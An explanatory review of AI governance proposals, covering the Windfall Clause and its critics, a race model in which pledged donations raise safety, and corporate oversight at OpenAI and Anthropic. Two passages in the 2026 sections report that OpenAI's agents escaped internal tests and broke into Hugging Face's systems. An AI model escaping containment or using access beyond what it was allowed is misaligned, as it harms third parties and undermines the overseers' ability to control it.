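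Investors could also move their money to companies that had not signed, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern. They suggested that a signatory could pay its donations in shares and sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. The analyst replied that this would make the clause easy to evade, because a start-up could keep issuing exempt shares until the clause covered perhaps 1 percent of the company, while without the exemption new investors would still bear the cost. This is probably the most serious of the economic objections, and it no longer applies only if every serious competitor signs.

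*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 forum post, is about who controls the donated money. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of a company that must donate half its profits. The executive's own claim falls from 10 to 5 percent of the profits, but he or she might also direct the donated 50 percent to favoured causes, including political ones. Winning the race could then matter more than it would without the clause, especially against a rival with opposite politics. The 2020 sketches avoid the worst of this problem by giving the money to a separate body, although the authors also suggested letting companies influence the spending to win their support. The post proposes that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance.

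The post also points out that a steep tax and a donation, both based on pre-tax profits, could together exceed everything the company earned. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a preprint of the conference version of *The Windfall Clause*, had suggested that the contract could relieve a company of its obligations once the combined burden passed a reasonable limit.

Enforcement may be harder in England than in the United States. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's analysis, English courts would probably award far too little in damages if a company broke the contract. A judge may consider a windfall too speculative to compensate before it arrives. English courts also tend to read duties of good faith narrowly, which makes it harder to stop a company from defeating the clause's purpose without breaking its wording. Drafters could state the purpose at the start of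 the contract and list forbidden manoeuvres. They could also choose another country's law, but the company would have to agree to the stricter law.

Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and wrote that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause. However, they did not expect one soon, and governments spend tax revenue mostly on their own citizens, so countries without a leading AI company would get little from national taxes.

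### Could the clause make an AI race safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to share money. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to an existing mathematical model of a race between developers and found that it could also make the race less dangerous.

Each firm in the model has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. A number called enmity measures how a firm feels about a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's best choice is:

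safety = lead over the nearest rival ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If all the firms have promised to donate 83 percent of the prize to causes they like fairly well, losing matters much less, because most of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. If the firms regard the donation as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.1 and the leader chooses full safety. Although the leader would give away most of the prize, its expected payoff, including the value it places on the donation, rises from 0.2 to 0.83 because a disaster is no longer likely to destroy the prize.

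Bova and colleagues found that firms gain from joining the Windfall Clause in many scenarios, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They also found that firms that joined early would seldom prefer to have no clause once they learned who was ahead.

These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which leaves out the problem of capital moving to firms that haven't signed. Firms also always keep their promises, and a disaster wipes out everyone's payoff. If firms sign before they know their own capabilities, the clause guarantees full safety only when they pledge the entire prize. The 2020 brackets are far lower. In the example above, donating 9.8 percent of the prize, the average rate for the $5 trillion company, would raise the safety level only from 0.2 to about 0.22. The model therefore supports a much more demanding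 clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

### The Windfall Trust and public wealth funds

The clause's influence is clearest in the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that shares its name with one of the 2020 sketches. It began at the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology and had helped fund the 2020 report. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* builds on the clause by proposing that the money be distributed through a fund that belongs to everyone on Earth and pays the poorest first. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation. The influence is documented, since the founders named the clause as their starting point.

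The trust's researchers have since become less confident in voluntary pledges. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, cites the 2020 report but calls its original formulation "likely insufficient", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits to stay below a threshold. She considers other ways to fund a global dividend, including equity stakes in AI firms, payments from companies that automate many jobs, and taxes that governments would pass on to an international fund. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, a guide for policymakers, also shifts the work from companies towards governments. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* also responds to the clause by name, and argues for giving people a fair stake in the economy from the start instead of compensating them afterwards.

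Politicians have taken up a related idea, public wealth funds that would hold shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one for the United States, and 70 percent of Americans support making AI firms share stock with such a fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

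The resemblance to the clause does not show that either politician drew on it. Norway and Alaska have long run public funds financed by oil money, and O'Keefe and colleagues discussed a fund for AI shares as an alternative proposed by someone else. They thought companies would resist such a fund more strongly than the clause because it would cost them more. But a fund that owns shares benefits from any rise in their value, even before a company makes a trillion-dollar profit.

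The authors thought the clause's main advantage over taxes was that the money would cross borders. National funds give up that advantage. Yelizarova's global dividend and Belfield's proposed AI agency, which would spread the benefits of AI among its members, both keep the aim of sharing across borders.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may support sharing profits partly as insurance against regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues had offered companies much the same reason to sign the Windfall Clause.

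The clause is now one proposal among many. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of the work people do. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) sorts the main plans for universal redistribution into a simple taxonomy.

### What AI companies have promised instead

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report, once capped its investors' returns, which would have had a similar effect, but it later removed the cap.

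Anthropic has come closest since then. In October 2026 it announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5 percent of its shares if stockholders approve, according to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. At the valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion reported before Anthropic went public, the first 5 percent would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion.

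As with the clause, the giving can grow with the company's success. The board decides whether to make the later contributions, whereas a signatory to the clause would owe them. The fund has the advantage of receiving its first shares even if Anthropic never earns a windfall. Under the 2020 brackets, a company owes nothing until its annual profits pass 0.1 percent of world output, now over $100 billion.

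Fortune (October 2026) reported in "Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk..." that Anthropic's seven co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. That percentage is higher than any rate in the clause, but the pledge covers only the founders' own shares and does not oblige Anthropic to donate any of its profits. The founders can also give the shares away without losing their voting control of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted a similar limit in their proposal, which would share the profits of advanced AI but leave the technology under private control.

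## Corporate governance of AI and the case of OpenAI

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) is about who can influence the companies that control advanced AI. Cihon wrote it with Jonas Schuett, then at the Legal Priorities Project, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who also worked with him on the certification paper.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum define corporate governance broadly, as the ways people manage, operate, regulate and finance companies. They reject the view that a company should aim only to maximise profits for its shareholders, but otherwise take no position on what the public interest is. Earlier researchers had called for new institutions to bring all the interested parties together, while Cihon, Schuett and Baum ask what each party could do without such institutions.

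### Nine kinds of actor

| Actor | Main levers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set policies, review projects, create ethics teams, shape the culture | Published principles may never reach practice |
| Workers | Design the systems, raise concerns, leak information, sign letters, walk out | Managers can fire them, especially if they are easy to replace |
| Investors | Vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares, sue | Most resolutions are non-binding, and founders may hold most of the votes |
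| Partners and competitors | Attach conditions to contracts and insurance, set an example | The largest AI companies can often dictate terms to partners |
| Industry consortia | Develop shared practices and standards | They may lobby for the industry at the public's expense |
| Nonprofits | Do research, campaign, build coalitions | They lack money, and some take it from AI companies |
| The public | Choose products, vote, protest | The issues are complex and switching products is hard |
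| The media | Investigate, publish leaks | Early research is hard to see from outside |
| Governments | Regulate, tax, buy, prosecute | Enforcement is expensive and often weak |

The paper's main finding is that these actors achieve most in combination. For example, in 2018 someone, probably a Google worker, told the website Gizmodo about Project Maven, in which Google was helping the US Department of Defense classify drone video. Once the story was public, other workers could object without having to reveal the project themselves, and over 3,000 signed an open letter. Google's managers then withdrew from the project.

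Companies took longer to change course on facial recognition. Researchers found racial and gender biases in the software, and the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's sales to governments. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter, and shareholders proposed two resolutions, which Amazon tried to keep off the ballot. These efforts didn't stop the sales. In 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling the technology to police, and Amazon and Microsoft soon followed. Microsoft's president acknowledged the other companies' decisions, but Cihon, Schuett and Baum accept that the protests might have led each company to act independently.

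Their third case is OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI held the model back partly because it feared misuse. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies and nonprofits, then organised discussions about publishing risky research and advised Salesforce on releasing a similar model.

Of the six worker campaigns the paper describes, two succeeded and one partly succeeded, all at Google. The three at Microsoft and Amazon failed, at least at first. About 6,000 Amazon employees signed a letter against using AI for oil extraction, twice as many as signed the Maven letter, but Amazon continued. The number of signatures therefore seems to matter less than how much managers depend on the signatories and how much meeting the demand would cost.

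### Who had power at OpenAI in 2023

No published analysis of OpenAI's structure appears to be based on the 2021 paper. OpenAI's later history can be used to test the framework, but it is not evidence of the paper's influence.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

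Investors also had no right to replace the nonprofit's board, so they lacked the strongest power that shareholders usually have. Only the board could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". According to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025), 91 percent of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner and investor, had offered Altman a job, which made the threat more credible. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

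Cihon, Schuett and Baum had written that workers with scarce skills have considerable power over managers, and that partners can too. In 2023, OpenAI's workers and partners both had this power, and together they defeated a board whose legal powers were never in doubt. Governments and the public had almost no part in the decision.

But the framework largely leaves out whether the winners used their power well. Workers at Google had opposed their managers over the social effects of a project, whereas those at OpenAI supported a chief executive against a board whose legal duty was to a charitable mission. The board explained its decision so poorly that outsiders could not easily judge whether the decision had served that mission. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls the outcome "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists", to the extent that the dispute was about existential risk. *Competing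 Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) draws the more general lesson that oversight is unsound if those it is supposed to restrain can put pressure on it.

The case also exposes a gap in the paper, which has no category for a nonprofit that owns or controls an AI company. The paper treats nonprofits as outsiders that do research or campaign, and it discusses boards mainly as bodies that shareholders elect.

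### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. That October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission.

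OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26 percent, Microsoft's as roughly 27 percent, and that of employees and other investors as 47 percent. The cap is gone, so the investor in the invented example above would now keep all $150 billion. The Foundation instead shares in the company's growth from the first dollar, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* reports that the Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, though it did not hold the new shares for most of that year.

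OpenAI could now raise money on ordinary terms, which was the change investors and managers most wanted. The attorneys general kept the nonprofit Foundation in charge. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, far more power than a 26 percent stake would normally give it.

The weakness is that the Foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical page published a year after the agreement, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who are not also on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee on safety and security. The other is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second such director. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The overlap probably does make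 decisions easier, but it also means that nine directors, including Altman, would have to overrule a company they help to run.

### Resignations and investigations in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from internal tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several of the kinds of actors discussed in the paper took action in the following months.

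David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safeguards.

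Cihon, Schuett and Baum list company culture among the ways managers can influence AI governance. They noted in 2021 that OpenAI tied pay to following its charter, but that it was unclear what else the leading companies were doing to put their principles into daily practice. A resignation can draw attention to a company's failure to do so, as Robinson's did, but one departure puts far less pressure on managers than the threat by 700 employees to leave in 2023.

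Federal investigators have more direct power. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. The House Oversight Committee had already begun investigating Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face incident.

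The 2021 paper had discussed this use of the FTC. The agency already prosecuted companies that broke their own privacy policies, and the authors, citing earlier work by Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant, suggested that it might also prosecute companies that broke their own AI principles. They were not optimistic, because Facebook had settled with the FTC in 2011 and gone on violating its privacy policy. In 2019 Facebook paid a record $5 billion, about 27 percent of that year's profit, which the authors thought a company might treat as a cost of doing business.

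A competitor may also have influenced OpenAI. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had similarly followed one another in ending facial recognition sales to police. In both cases, the influence of competitors is hard to separate from that of public pressure, which Anthropic and OpenAI also faced.

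### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic separates its overseers from its owners more clearly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company, Fortune reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's filing to go public. The founders lose this power if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

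Investors once asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to create a board committee on risks to society. The attempt failed partly because the founders, who held most of the votes, did not support it. Anthropic's founders could likewise resist shareholders, whether they wanted faster growth or more caution.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' written safety policies on board oversight. OpenAI gets 90 percent because its safety committee can review decisions and its board can reverse them. Anthropic gets 25 percent because it lacks a board committee on risk, though it is the only company with a clear additional overseer outside the board. The scores measure only written provisions, and OpenAI's board also had ample powers on paper in 2023, when employees and investors revolted over its dismissal of Altman. A board chosen by Anthropic's trust might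 face the same revolt if it dismissed Amodei.

### Who has used the paper

The clearest later use of the 2021 paper is in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), which Schuett, one of its co-authors, wrote with Reuel and Carlier. *How to design an AI ethics board* cites the earlier paper for the role of boards of directors, for the claim that outsiders can hold a company to its published principles, and for the mixed record of whistleblowing at large AI companies. The 2021 paper had counted the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, as a success because the company followed the board's advice against selling facial recognition. The 2023 paper adds that nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022 after Axon announced plans for drones armed with tasers.

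*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites the paper for its informal definition of AI as whatever people generally consider to be AI, but Schuett's proposal also extends the paper's advice on risk management. Internal auditors would check how well the company handles risk and report directly to the board, so that directors would not have to rely on what managers tell them.

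The evidence outside this circle is thin. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* includes a summary of the paper, but Schuett wrote it. Choung, David and Seberger (2023), in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, cite the paper for the general point that technology companies influence both AI and its regulation. They base their framework on trust between governments, companies and citizens.

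*Who Can Say No?* comes closest to the 2021 paper in its approach but does not cite it. It also lists actors who could each apply pressure separately, including laboratories, governments, investors and the companies that use AI, and it credits the idea of many centres of control to work by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others. It sets a stricter standard than a list of levers, defining control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, with consequences for failing to do so. It proposes that every important decision have a named owner, that an outside supervisor have authority to stop work, and that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. As a first step, a company could act alone by recording its decisions and publishing who holds each power, both times, and a limit it sets for itself,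 so that outsiders could see if it crossed that limit. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the result.

### Criticisms and replies

The paper wrongly states, as evidence of companies' importance, that corporate researchers published over 50 percent more AI papers than academics in the United States in 2018. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute issued a correction in October 2021, noting that academics publish substantially more, but the article on the journal's website still contains the claim. The error does little harm to the paper's argument, which depends on what companies build and sell. The institute also notes that companies run about half of all projects to develop artificial general intelligence, including some of the largest.

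A more important weakness is that the paper lists options without ranking them. A funder with $1 million could not learn from it whether to support whistleblowers, shareholder campaigns or journalists. The authors acknowledge this, describe their cases as partly a convenience sample, and reply that the best option depends on the company and the problem. In its summary, the institute goes a little further, saying that managers are often especially influential. OpenAI's history partly supports the authors' reply, since the same employees who could restore a chief executive in 2023 might have much less influence over a single product launch. But the authors could have compared similar cases, such as their six worker campaigns, to find out when each option tends to work.

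Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, raised a more fundamental objection after the 2023 crisis. According to Board Agenda, he argued that no company structure can contain catastrophic risks from AI for long and that governments must do it. He said a company that is serious about its social purpose has to restrain its executives as well as its investors, and he knew of no design that reliably keeps the profit motive from taking over. Making directors independent is not enough, because they also need a reason to pursue the social goal. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, but only as a transitional measure.

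Cihon, Schuett and Baum could accept much of this. They count governments among their nine actors, and they defend action by the others partly because governments respond slowly to new technology. The 2025 restructuring supports Tallarita's argument, because two state officials had to intervene to keep the nonprofit in control. But governments also depend on people inside the companies. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, and the company understood its significance only after an audit in July. A regulator would probably not have learned of it any sooner without inspectors on site or a safe way for the engineers to report it.
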